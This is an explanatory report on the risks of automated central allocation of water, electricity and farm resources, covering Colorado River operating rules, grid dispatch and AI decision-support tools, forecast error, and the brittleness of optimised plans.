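# Risks of automated central allocation of water, energy and agricultural resources

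## How automated systems divide water, electricity and farm resources

An allocation system is the data, forecasts, rules and software used to decide who gets how much of a scarce resource. Electricity grids have depended on such systems for decades. A program collects offers from power plants and calculates every few minutes which plants should run. River authorities run computer simulations of their reservoirs before deciding how much water to release and how much each state or irrigation district may take. Farm agencies pay out drought support based on rainfall records and satellite images. Allocation is central when one body or program sets the shares of many users across a region.

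A modern grid could hardly run without central allocation, but mistakes in central allocation affect many people at once. Forecasts can be wrong, plans can fail in unexpected weather, and the people who need help most can be missed when need is measured poorly. Whoever runs the program also gains power over those who depend on it. Very few AI systems allocate resources entirely on their own, so most evidence about these risks comes from statistical models, market algorithms and fixed rules. Lessons from one kind of system do not always apply to another.

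### From measurement to settlement

Most allocation systems go through the same steps. Instruments such as river gauges, electricity meters and weather stations measure the resource and the demand for it, and satellites are increasingly used to estimate how much water a field has used. A model forecasts supply and demand for the period ahead. The system then turns the forecast into shares, either by applying a rule written in advance or by optimising, which means searching for the plan that scores best on a stated measure. The operator issues orders to release water, generate electricity or reduce use. In the last step, settlement, the operator compares what users took with what it allowed them, and bills or pays them accordingly.

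The whole cycle takes a year on the Colorado River. The river supplies more than 40 million people and 5.5 million acres of farmland, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The Bureau, a federal agency, runs the dams that hold back Lake Powell upstream and Lake Mead downstream. Its *August 2026 Most Probable 24-Month Study* (2026) reports that July's inflow to Lake Powell, corrected for the effect of dams further up, was 9 percent of the 1991–2020 average. Forecasters expected 3.58 million acre-feet for the full water year, October to September, or 37 percent of average (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The Bureau used that forecast in a month-by-month simulation of its reservoirs.

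The Bureau then applies the written rule in the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), which bases the starting point for the year's release on the level that the August study projects for Lake Powell on 1 October. The Bureau first tests a release of 8.23 million acre-feet if that level is at least 3,565 feet above sea level, 8.0 million if it is between 3,540 and 3,565 feet, and 7.0 million if it is below 3,540 feet. If the simulation shows that even 7.0 million would pull the lake under 3,510 feet during the year, as it did in August 2026, the Bureau announces a range of 6.0 to 7.0 million and waits until April to set the final figure. The Guidelines also cut deliveries to Arizona, California and Nevada by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, to 6.25 million. If the three states sign their sharing agreement, Arizona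 gets 2.04 million, California 3.96 million and Nevada 0.25 million. The Bureau reconciles these amounts through annual accounts of what each state consumed.

Australia's main electricity market goes through a similar cycle every five minutes. Dispatch means instructing power plants or reservoirs how much to produce or release, and when. Generators submit prices and quantities, and a dispatch engine run by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) accepts the cheapest offers first until they cover expected demand, according to *Coordinating the dispatch of power across the national electricity market* by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules. Each run is followed by checks for problems such as manifestly incorrect inputs, which may require a rerun. WattClarity's *The Dispatch Interval in the Real World* lists these checks and the electronic links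 that carry the results to the generators. AEMO then meters the electricity and settles the payments.

Sometimes no plan can respect every limit at once. AEMO regards it as unacceptable for the engine to stop and leave the grid without instructions, so every constraint carries a penalty price, set as a multiple of the market's price cap. AEMO's *Dispatch information* describes how these penalties steer the engine to the next-best plan and control which limits it breaks. People rank the limits beforehand, and the engine applies that ranking when nobody has time to discuss it.

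Pasture, Rangeland, Forage insurance, which the US Department of Agriculture subsidises for ranchers and hay growers, uses no optimiser or machine learning. The programme divides the country into grid squares a quarter of a degree on a side and compares the rain in each square, over two-month periods, with the historical norm. If a rancher insures at 90 percent of normal rainfall and the square receives 60 percent, the programme pays (90 − 60) / 90, or a third of the sum insured for that period. No adjuster visits the ranch; the programme uses rainfall as a proxy for the grass the rancher lost. Unlike the river, the programme does not divide a fixed stock, so one rancher's payment does not shrink when a neighbour also collects.

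### The two optimisation problems

Where a system optimises, it needs an objective function, the quantity that the software is told to make as large or as small as possible, and constraints, the limits that a plan must respect. For electricity the basic problem is to

minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ

subject to Σ gᵢ = D, 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ for every plant i, and |fₖ| ≤ Fₖ for every line k.

Here gᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ is its cost per unit, and Gᵢ is the most it can produce. D is demand, fₖ is the flow on line k, and Fₖ is the most that line can carry. The goal is to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading a plant or a line. AEMO describes its engine as maximising the value of trade, which is equivalent when demand is fixed.

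Suppose one plant can produce 200 megawatts at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, another can produce 200 at 60 dollars, and demand is 250 megawatts. The cheaper plant runs at full capacity, the other supplies the remaining 50 megawatts, and an hour of electricity costs 7,000 dollars. If the line from the cheaper plant can carry only 150 megawatts, the other plant must supply 100, and the hourly cost rises to 9,000 dollars even though the plants and demand are unchanged. Much of the work in a grid control room involves transmission limits like this one.

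For water the usual aim is to

maximise Σ vⱼxⱼ

subject to Σ xⱼ ≤ S and 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every user j,

where xⱼ is the water delivered to user j, vⱼ the value of a unit there, dⱼ the amount the user wants and S the available supply. Practical versions add canal capacities and legal minimum flows, and let the value of a unit fall as a user receives more.

A hypothetical river basin supplies one city and two farm districts, A and B. Seasonal supply is uncertain, with a mean of 100 units of water and a standard deviation of 20. The city needs 30 units, which the planners treat as a constraint to be met first. Each district wants 50 units, so total requests come to 130. A unit of water is worth 500 in district A, where farmers grow more valuable crops, and 300 in district B.

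If supply is exactly 100, the optimiser gives the city 30, district A 50 and district B 20. The farm deliveries are then worth 50 × 500 + 20 × 300 = 31,000, compared with 28,000 if the districts received 35 each. But whenever supply is between 80 and 130, the entire shortfall comes out of district B's share. In a season one standard deviation below the mean, B gets no water, while A still gets everything it asked for. The objective function adds up value across the basin without accounting for who bears the risk.

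### Central is one thing, automated another

How centralized a decision is and how automated it is are separate questions, though discussions of these systems often conflate them. Management of the Colorado River is highly centralized, with one federal department setting releases for a river that seven US states share, but people make the decisions. The Guidelines leave the Secretary of the Interior with full legal authority over the dams and require consultation with states and tribes when levels fall far enough. A controller that opens a valve whenever a soil sensor reads dry is entirely automated but governs only one field. Australia's electricity dispatch is both centralized and automated. The distinction matters because centralization and automation need different remedies. Putting a person back in charge would not stop one wrong forecast from affecting every user on the river.

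Automation also varies in degree. Delegation means letting a system's output take effect, wholly or by default, without a fresh human decision. Pure decision support involves no delegation. For example, GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, proposes ways to relieve an overloaded line, but the operator makes every decision and carries it out, which can mean telephoning a colleague to have a switch thrown. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) call this "assistance mode" in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*.

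Great Britain's electricity system operator launched its Open Balancing Platform in December 2023. Engineers choose from an optimised list of batteries and small power plants and send hundreds of instructions with a single button, according to the launch announcement (National Grid ESO, 2023). An engineer still decides whether to send each batch but can hardly weigh every instruction in it.

Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, provides the clearest documented case of a grid operator letting an AI tool act without prior review. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, describes a tool called the Optimizer that predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need (power bought at short notice to keep supply and demand in balance), selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators check the results afterwards. Australia's market engine also sends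 out instructions without anyone approving each five-minute run.

The more automated the system, the earlier people must make the hard choices. GridOptions can present several plans and let the operator weigh safety against effort on the day. With an automatic system, people must set those weights in advance, as with the Australian penalty prices.

### What kind of software

The term "AI" covers very different kinds of system. A fixed rule, such as the Colorado elevation bands or the rainfall formula, gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone with the inputs can check it by hand. A statistical model uses past data to estimate a quantity, such as tomorrow's demand. A mathematical optimiser, such as the Australian dispatch engine, searches for the best plan under stated constraints.

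A learned controller learns how to act by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes one for power grids, trained with a variant of AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for chess and Go. When a line overloads, the system compares rerouting the power with changing the output of power plants and picks whichever relieves the line more. A language-model agent is a program built around a model like those behind chatbots. It reads documents, calls other software and writes up its findings.

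Real systems combine these methods. For example, a statistical forecast can feed an optimiser, with a fixed rule overriding both when a reservoir runs low. The label "AI" can also mislead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. But GridOptions is much closer to a route planner than to a chatbot. Its core combines dynamic programming with engineers' rules of thumb and a shortest-path search, according to *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026).

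### What is in use in late 2026

Conventional software still does most of the dividing. Market engines like Australia's clear trades around the clock. According to Britain's system operator, now called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), an older program, the Legacy Dispatch Algorithm, works out a least-cost plan, and the newer Open Balancing Platform creates bulk instructions to meet that plan's target for each zone. When the platform launched, the operator planned for it to replace the existing balancing system by 2027, according to NESO's *First stages of Open Balancing Platform go live*.

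Control rooms use AI mainly for advice, and GridOptions is the best-documented example. It exists because of a gap in market design. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) explains that Europe's coupled day-ahead market accounts for the lines between price zones but not those inside each zone, so grid operators have to clear the resulting overloads afterwards. They can pay power plants to change their output, or they can reroute the power at almost no cost by opening and closing switches inside substations.

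Good switching plans are hard to find by hand. TenneT judges a plan for the next day on four counts: the heaviest line loading if any single piece of equipment fails, how complicated the network becomes, how many times the configuration changes, and how many hours the network spends outside its normal layout. Groeneveld and colleagues tested an exact method that lists every plan that can't be improved on one count without doing worse on another. On real data for a badly congested day, it took under three minutes, not counting a preparatory calculation of power flows. It also found plans with little switching and no overloads that a search method modelled on evolution had missed. The method treats the forecast as certain and leaves out voltage and stability, so an operator still has to check a plan before carrying it out.

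Actual use is still limited. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions covered only eight substations, and that even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 percent. When Viebahn and colleagues studied the tool, its only users were eight senior operators. All eight completed the test tasks, some with help, and their trust in the tool scored 69 out of 100, which the study rates as moderate. The test included no case in which the tool proposed a poor plan, so the results don't show whether operators would catch one. In a benchmarking report on switching software, NESO found no product that yet handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale.

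One large grid operator uses language-model agents in a supporting role. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. The tool reviews requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance, flags anomalies and suggests next steps. It was in production by mid-2026, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Each night it reviews more than 500 requests for the following day in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies the tool, and gives no figure for how often it misses a problem. The tool does not dispatch power, but maintenance records feed the operator's market and reliability studies, so an undetected error can make those studies wrong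 about which plants and lines are available.

Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, a set of language-model agents meant to assist grid operators, is further from daily use. Researchers have tested it on standard grid models, and conventional solvers produce all its numbers, a sensible precaution against invented figures. Some other efforts are still only planned or funded. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid operations (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*), and NESO's Volta programme aims to bring machine learning into forecasting and dispatch decisions.

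Water allocation is less automated, at least on the public record. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Securing freshwater for all* surveys AI for forecasting water demand and managing irrigation and dams, and mostly describes prediction, monitoring or research. *La inteligencia artificial anticipa la demanda de agua* (Arantxa G., 2026) reports that a system in the Canary Islands forecasts water demand with an error of 2.8 percent to help run desalination plants. Researchers at Virginia Tech have built a model to help policymakers weigh farms' water needs against those of chip factories, according to Water Online's *As National Drought Deepens, A New AI Model Helps Balance Water Demands* (2026). China is building digital twins, or live computer copies, of whole river basins. None of these systems decides on its own how much water each user gets.

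### Why operators adopt these tools

The most obvious reason to automate is speed. A British control-room engineer used to need about 30 seconds to send one instruction to a battery or small power plant, until an upgrade to the older software cut that to 10 seconds. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Mechanism System Updates* estimates that this allowed 300 instructions a day instead of 100. Batteries and small plants are multiplying, and no plausible number of engineers could instruct them all one at a time.

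The scale of the work matters even when decisions are not urgent. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues say that substation switching is neglected because of a "combinatorial explosion", meaning that there are too many possible combinations for anyone to search by hand. Khuhro reports that analysts in California spent around 40 hours reviewing maintenance requests for each day of outages.

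Switching is also cheaper than paying power plants to change their output, and Swissgrid's Optimizer always takes the most economical offers. Steiner, writing for the company, gives no figures for savings or errors, so the size of the savings is unclear.

According to Steiner, the Optimizer began as a decision-support tool. Control-room staff with decades of experience doubted that a machine would do better than they did, and they hardly used it, partly because consulting it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company made the tool run automatically, removing the human step, which had become the slow part of the process.

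## Forecast error and the promises built on it

Swissgrid's Optimizer buys control energy when a model predicts that the grid will need it, and the Colorado River's yearly release is initially set using a simulated lake level. Such predictions are never exactly right, and the harm from an error depends largely on what the operator has promised based on the forecast and how late that promise can still be changed.

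Forecast error is the predicted supply or demand minus the actual amount. If a forecaster predicts 100 units of water and 80 arrive, the error is plus 20. Bias is the average error over many forecasts. A forecaster who is 20 units too high one year and 20 too low the next has no bias, even though both forecasts were far off. The California Nevada River Forecast Center, a field office of the US National Weather Service, checks for bias by plotting the percentage error of its middle forecast for every year from 1990 to 2023.

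Calibration is how closely a forecast's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. An 80 percent range, for example, should contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative if its range is too wide to plan around.

### How much water to promise

Take the hypothetical basin again, where the season's supply has a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and assume that supply follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Before planting, the water authority has to announce how much it will deliver. Promising a unit that never arrives costs 4, because by then a farmer has paid for seed and labour and loses the crop. Withholding a unit that was available costs 1, because the water stays in the reservoir for later use. If Q is the promise and S the supply, the authority wants to

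minimise 4 × E[max(Q − S, 0)] + 1 × E[max(S − Q, 0)],

where E means the average over all the supplies that might occur.

The solution comes from asking what happens when the authority promises a little more. Let F(Q) be the probability that supply falls short of Q. With that probability, the extra unit doesn't exist and promising it costs 4. With probability 1 − F(Q) the unit does exist, and promising it avoids a cost of 1. The authority should keep raising the promise until the two balance:

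4F(Q) = 1 − F(Q), so F(Q) = 1/5.

The best promise is therefore the 20th percentile of supply. In a normal distribution, this is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, or 100 − 0.84 × 20 ≈ 83 units. The authority expects to break this promise in one season out of five. In general, if each over-promised unit causes a loss of o and each withheld unit causes a loss of u, the best promise fails with probability u / (u + o). The median forecast is the best promise only when the two losses are equal.

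All of this assumes that the forecast describes the river correctly. Suppose the climate has dried, and the true mean is 80 with a standard deviation of 30. The promise of 83 units now fails about 54 percent of the time. The table compares it with two other promises.

| Promise | Fails if the forecast is right | Average cost | Fails if the true mean is 80 and the standard deviation 30 | Average cost |
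|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 50% | 40 | 75% | 103 |
| 83 units | 20% | 28 | 54% | 65 |
| 55 units | 1% | 46 | 20% | 42 |

Promising the mean flow leads to large losses even when the authority knows the exact odds. A promise of 55 units, the 20th percentile of the drier river's flow, would waste a good deal of water if the old climate still held. But an authority that can't tell which climate it is in risks slightly more by promising 83 units than by promising 55. Promising 83 adds 23 to the lowest achievable loss if the river has dried, while promising 55 adds 18 if it hasn't.

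The bias causes most of the damage. The 83-unit promise would fail 56 percent of the time if only the mean fell to 80, and 29 percent of the time if only the standard deviation rose to 30. A safety margin sized for ordinary year-to-year variation gives little protection against a forecast that is wrong in the same direction every year.

An authority can reduce the problem by starting with a low allocation and revising it. California's State Water Project, which carries water from the north of the state to cities and farms further south, announces a percentage of contracted deliveries around the start of December and usually adjusts it three or four times. For 2024 it began at 10 percent, rose to 30 percent in March and finished at 40 percent in April, according to an analysis of the California Legislature's forecasting bill *SB 224* (2025). This avoids promising users water they won't receive,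 but the increases come too late to be of much use to a farmer who has to order seed in January.

### California's missing runoff in 2021

California's Department of Water Resources, which runs the State Water Project, also forecasts the runoff that everyone else relies on. Its Bulletin 120, issued monthly from February to May, predicts each watershed's runoff from April through July, giving a median and an 80 percent range. In 2021 the forecast came from a statistical model. Staff entered the snow, rain and runoff measured so far, filled in the months ahead mostly with historical medians, and calculated total runoff with an equation fitted to past years.

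In February 2021, the California Department of Water Resources' median forecast for the Sacramento and San Joaquin regions together was 7.0 million acre-feet. The department lowered it to 6.0 million in March, 5.7 million in April and 4.0 million in May. About 3.5 million arrived. The California State Auditor's *Department of Water Resources* (2023) found that even the bottom of April's range was 385,000 acre-feet too high. Across all the state's watersheds, the average error of that year's February medians was more than 100 percent, compared with 20 to 50 percent in the four years before.

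A good 80 percent range misses one year in five, so one miss doesn't show that a range is badly calibrated. The ranges for February, March and April all missed, but for the same reason, so they count for little more than one miss. The department itself reported in 2018 that its forecast errors had grown in most river basins since 1997, which is a better sign of a lasting problem.

The immediate cause was dry soil. Heat and wildfire had parched it in 2020, so in spring 2021 it soaked up much of the melting snow before the water reached the rivers. The department's equation had no input for soil moisture. The California Nevada River Forecast Center used a model that tracked it, and cut its forecasts much faster. In March 2021 the department's staff emailed the centre to ask why its forecasts were so much lower. After the centre explained about the soil, they tried to adjust their model but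 struggled, probably because it wasn't built to take such data.

The centre also overestimated the 2021 runoff. Over the five years that the California State Auditor compared, the centre's first forecasts of each season were about as inaccurate as the department's, and only its forecasts in later months were more accurate. Turlock Irrigation District, whose model also used climate-related data, did not consistently beat the department. Better inputs helped forecasters recognise a bad year sooner, but not as early as February.

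The consequences depended on the rules attached to the forecast. El Dorado Irrigation District's hydroelectric licence requires it to leave a minimum flow in the river, and that minimum rises with the department's median forecast of inflow to Folsom Lake. Because the April forecast was too high, the district had to let through water it would otherwise have stored. Its director of operations put the loss at 925 acre-feet, about a year's use for 2,750 households. The water stayed in the river, where the licence is meant to protect wildlife, so the error moved it from one use to another.

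It was mostly luck that the error did not have a much larger consequence. The median forecast is also used to calculate an index that places each year in a legal class, from wet to critical, and the class determines how much water the state and federal projects must let through to the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. The year before had been dry, and the index already put 2021 in the lowest class in February, so lowering the forecast later could not change the class. With a wetter start, the same error could have put the year in the wrong class and required the projects to release more water from their reservoirs or pump less to their customers.

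The department rejected the California State Auditor's conclusion that it had been slow to account for climate change. It pointed to the climate programme it set up in 2008 and to years of work with NASA, federal agencies and universities, and it argued that tools for unprecedented conditions take time to build. Its forecasting manager also objected to judging forecasts by the median, because the department publishes a range. That is a reasonable defence of the forecasters, but a licence based only on the median ignores the range. It also treats a forecast that is too high as no worse than one that is too low, regardless of how much each error harms people downstream.

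### What California has changed since

By May 2024 the department had set up a formal process for checking its forecasts against what happened, according to the California Legislature's analysis. It had only partly replaced its forecasting model and expected to need another five to ten years to finish because of tight budgets. Legislators then passed a bill, with one vote against, requiring updated models by January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary. In the veto message, reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 224*, Newsom wrote that the department had carried out the audit's recommendations and that the audit had found no unnecessary release of water. The audit did, however, find fault with the department's records of its releases. The veto became final on 2 March 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 224*.

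In *DWR Continues to Improve Forecasting as Spring Heats up in California*, the department's director, Nemeth (2026), lists changes to its forecasting. Forecasters now use six-to-ten-day weather outlooks and, in key watersheds, a model that simulates snowpack physics. A new tool estimates soil moisture from the few sensors in the mountains. A dashboard shows the department's forecasts beside those of the federal centre and others, so a gap like the one in March 2021 should be visible without exchanging emails. Nemeth gives no figures on whether the forecasts have become more accurate.

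The forecasts still rely on historical data for most of the season. The March 2026 forecast used three days of observed weather and up to ten days of predicted weather, then assumed median conditions after that (California Department of Water Resources, 2026). Nobody can predict late May weather in early March, so some such assumption is unavoidable. But if springs are getting hotter and drier, a historical median will tend to be too optimistic, and the error will look like bad luck each time.

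A forecast can also track the wrong quantity, as happened in the spring of 2026. An exceptionally warm March melted much of the snow early, and by late April the statewide snowpack was 22 percent of normal. Projected runoff for April to July was far below normal, but runoff for the whole water year was near normal or only slightly below in most places, according to the California Nevada River Forecast Center's *Water Resources Update* (2026). Much of the water had come before April. A rule that uses April–July runoff to measure the year's supply would have classed an early melt as a severe shortage, although water that runs off in March is harder to keep for summer.

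### Thresholds on the Colorado River

El Dorado lost a modest amount of water through its error, but rules with sharp thresholds can turn a small forecast error into a large change in deliveries. When the Colorado River's reservoirs began to fall after 2000, the existing criteria included no objective way to operate them at low levels, so the federal government adopted interim guidelines in 2007, according to the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026).

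The 2007 guidelines applied a fixed rule to the results of a simulation. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation projected the level of Lake Mead on the following 1 January. If the projection was above 1,075 feet, Arizona, California and Nevada could expect their normal deliveries. If it was between 1,050 and 1,075 feet, their combined deliveries for the year dropped by 333,000 acre-feet. The cut grew to 417,000 acre-feet below 1,050 feet and 500,000 below 1,025. An agreement in 2019 added to these reductions.

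Suppose Lake Mead is heading for 1,077 feet, and the August projection has no bias but an error with a standard deviation of 3 feet. About one time in four, the projection will come out at or below 1,075 feet and trigger a cut of 333,000 acre-feet that the lake's actual level would not have required. If the lake is heading for 1,073 feet, the projection will miss a required cut just as often. If the same cut were phased in evenly over ten feet, an error of one foot would change deliveries by about 33,000 acre-feet. Negotiators still have reasons to prefer steps, because seven states can agree on a short list of numbers and anyone can check which one applies.

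Under the rules that took effect in October 2026, the main cut to the three states is 1.25 million acre-feet in each of the two years, whatever the August projection shows. Lake Powell's release still depends on the weather, so the 2027 figure stays open until April. Until then, the Bureau of Reclamation will adjust releases to try to keep the lake at or above 3,510 feet, which is 20 feet above the level at which the dam's turbines stop. Below that level, water can leave only through the lower outlets, which the Department of the Interior does not trust for prolonged use.

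Waiting until April helps because most of the winter's snow has fallen by then and forecasters can measure it instead of guessing, but uncertainty remains. If the three states' deliveries are fixed while the inflow from Lake Powell can vary by a million acre-feet, Lake Mead has to absorb the difference. In August 2026 both lakes hit record lows, and together they held 12.5 million acre-feet. Storage allows an operator to keep a promise after a bad forecast, and the river has less of it than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

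The new guidelines still use thresholds. When Lake Powell is higher, an August projection just under 3,540 feet instead of just above it lowers the starting release by a million acre-feet. Because that projection is made only weeks ahead, its error should be much smaller than the error in a projection for January. The guidelines last only two years unless the states agree on something longer, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). A badly placed threshold will therefore do less lasting harm than one fixed for two decades.

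The 2026 water year shows why officials wanted the flexibility. That spring, after the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, the Department of the Interior cut its scheduled release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6.0 million. It also decided to send Lake Powell up to a million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream. Establishing bias in the August projections would require comparing many years of them, not just one, with the levels that followed. But according to the department, flows were significantly below average in nearly half the years from 2008 to 2025, so a planner who assumed average inflows would often have promised too much.

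### AI weather models and record extremes

Better weather forecasts would help with all of this, and machine learning has improved them a great deal. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. On many standard measures they match or beat conventional models, which calculate the movement of air and heat from physical equations, and they need only a fraction of the computing power to run.

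AI weather models are less reliable when the weather breaks records. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It tested them on heat, cold and wind beyond anything previously recorded at that place. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, with hot records too cool and cold records too warm. They did worse the further an event went beyond the old record.

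The likely explanation is similar to what went wrong in California in 2021. When a model fitted to past cases is applied to conditions outside their range, its forecasts tend to fall back towards those cases. Physical equations, by contrast, hold at temperatures that no station has yet recorded. An operator who chose a model by its average score could therefore get better forecasts on most days but worse ones during a heatwave that melts the snowpack a month early.

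It is uncertain how far the result applies to water allocation. The test covered heat, cold and wind, while a reservoir operator cares at least as much about rain and snow. The three AI models also date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may handle extremes better. But the concern applies beyond weather models. After 2021, California's Department of Water Resources used machine learning to build new runoff equations from the years 1991 to 2020. Using 30 years of data instead of 50 keeps the equations closer to the present climate, but it also means the data include fewer extreme years.

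### Where forecasts save water

Forecasts can still help operators despite their errors. Many dams follow a flood rule written decades ago, which requires the operator to keep a set amount of space empty on each date in the rainy season. If a storm fills that space, the operator must release the water, even when the next two weeks are forecast to be dry. Nemeth describes how, under such rules, California's large reservoirs at Shasta and Oroville could not store much of the early snowmelt in March 2026, because they had to leave room for a late storm that might not come.

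Forecast-informed reservoir operation loosens the calendar-based rules for how much water a reservoir may hold. The operator lowers the reservoir when forecasters see a large storm approaching, and otherwise may keep water that the old rules would have sent downstream. Lake Mendocino, in northern California, was the pilot site, and its revised manual changed the flood schedule for the first time in the dam's 66 years, according to UC San Diego's *New Forecast Informed Decision Making Tool Implemented at Lake Mendocino*. The Bureau of Reclamation estimates the benefits there at 9.4 or 9.9 million dollars a year, depending on the version of the rules, based on a simulation of 1985 to 2017.

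The approach relies on a much easier forecast than the one in Bulletin 120. The operator needs to know whether a big storm will arrive in the next several days, which meteorologists can often predict with some confidence, and can revise the decision every day. A seasonal runoff forecast has to cover months of unknown weather, and farmers who rely on it may plant only once. Anghileri et al. (2016) estimated that the value of longer-range streamflow forecasts at Lake Oroville was on average 35 percent less than that of perfect forecasts. Even imperfect seasonal forecasts were therefore useful, at least in that simulation.

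The largest estimate of the savings comes from a study by Tom Corringham, Denali Pinto and colleagues, published in *Environmental Research: Water* in August 2026. It covers 20 reservoirs that provide about half of the state's surface storage. On average, forecast-informed operation would add about 315,000 acre-feet a year, worth $100 million to $200 million to farms and cities, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (2026). In wet years the gain would be nearly 500,000 acre-feet.

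The average gain is only about 1.5 percent of the reservoirs' capacity, so it doesn't depend on exceptionally accurate forecasts. A more ambitious scenario assumes a gain of 5 percent, or about a million acre-feet, and might require better forecasts and some rebuilding. These are projections for reservoirs that mostly still follow the old rules, and several of the authors work at the Scripps centre that leads the programme. They recommend studying each reservoir separately to establish feasibility, cost and environmental effects. More of the extra water also comes in wet years than in dry ones, when users need it most.

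The use of forecasts for flood control has been tested more severely, at least in simulation. Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues compared three ways of using forecasts at Lake Oroville. Their work is summarised by CW3E (2026), the Scripps centre for research on western weather and water. They took four historical floods, enlarged them to sizes expected once in 100, 200 or 300 years, and generated 100 artificial sets of forecasts with the same typical errors as the real ones. They then calculated how much empty space the reservoir would need under each method to get through the floods safely.

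An optimiser that recalculated the best releases every day performed very well with the original forecasts, but its results varied much more than the other methods' across the artificial ones. A simple rule that triggered releases based on the forecast inflow over the next one to five days was less sensitive to errors but saved less space. A third method released water according to how many of the possible forecasts would overfill the reservoir, and training it on the artificial forecasts seemed to make it perform better in new conditions. For floods smaller than the 300-year flood, nearly all the methods needed substantially less empty space than the dam's present rule requires.

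The simple rule planned for the 70th percentile of forecast inflow, which is more water than the median, because underestimating inflow is worse than overestimating it when an operator is preparing for a flood. The hypothetical authority promised the 20th percentile for the opposite reason. In many of the simulations, how much weight the planners gave to flood risk mattered more than which method they chose.

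If a predicted storm fails to arrive, the operator has released water unnecessarily. This risk looks manageable at Lake Oroville. In the simulations, the water released ahead of storms was well below the inflow during the rest of the year, so the lake could refill even when forecasts were too high. CW3E warns that reservoirs with less dependable late-season inflow may have less room for error.

There are still few results from dams that have changed their rules. At Prado Dam in southern California, operators have used forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) since February 2025 under a temporary exemption that lets them store water three feet higher than before. They stored an extra 628 acre-feet in the 2025–26 water year, according to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*. An earlier assessment, announced in Orange County Water District's *New report confirms benefits of FIRO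 strategy in enhancing water management*, had predicted that 4,000 to 6,000 additional acre-feet a year would reach the groundwater basin. The first full year's gain was far below that prediction, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one year's storms can be unhelpful and the partners are still considering a higher storage level.

Federal policy now favours forecast-informed operation anyway. When the Army Corps of Engineers updates the manual for one of its reservoirs, the law requires it to include this approach "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Western States Water Council, 2026).

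## Optimised plans that fail when conditions change

A plan is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions differ modestly from those it was designed for. This can happen even when the forecast is right on average, so more accurate forecasts would not make every optimised plan safe.

Suppose a canal can carry 100 cubic metres of water per second before it spills over its banks, and a program schedules a flow of exactly 100. Side streams and imprecise gates make the real flow 5 higher or 5 lower, equally often. The forecast is unbiased and its errors are small, but the canal overtops half the time and may lose part of its bank. A schedule of 95 would give farmers slightly less water and keep the canal within its limits. Unlike California's 2021 runoff forecast, which caused trouble because it was badly wrong, this schedule fails with errors of ordinary size.

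### Why the cheapest plan has no room to spare

Optimisers tend to produce plans like the canal schedule because, in a linear problem such as the basic dispatch and water problems, each further step in a given direction improves the plan by the same amount. The program therefore keeps going until it reaches a limit. A limit that the plan reaches is called a binding constraint, and the distance to a limit it doesn't reach is called slack.

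In the earlier example of two power plants, the best plan loads the cheaper plant's line to its limit of 150 megawatts. If hot weather cuts the line's safe limit by a tenth, to 135 megawatts, the plan overloads the line by 15 megawatts, and the operator has to raise the expensive plant's output at short notice. If that plant can't respond quickly enough, the operator must disconnect customers or risk losing the line. Planning for 135 megawatts from the start avoids the problem but raises the hourly cost from 9,000 to 9,600 dollars.

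Each megawatt of slack on that line costs 40 dollars an hour, the price difference between the two plants, and helps only when something goes wrong. An optimiser will therefore remove it unless someone has made it a constraint. Running at a limit is fine if the limit already includes a sensible safety margin, since any further slack is then wasted.

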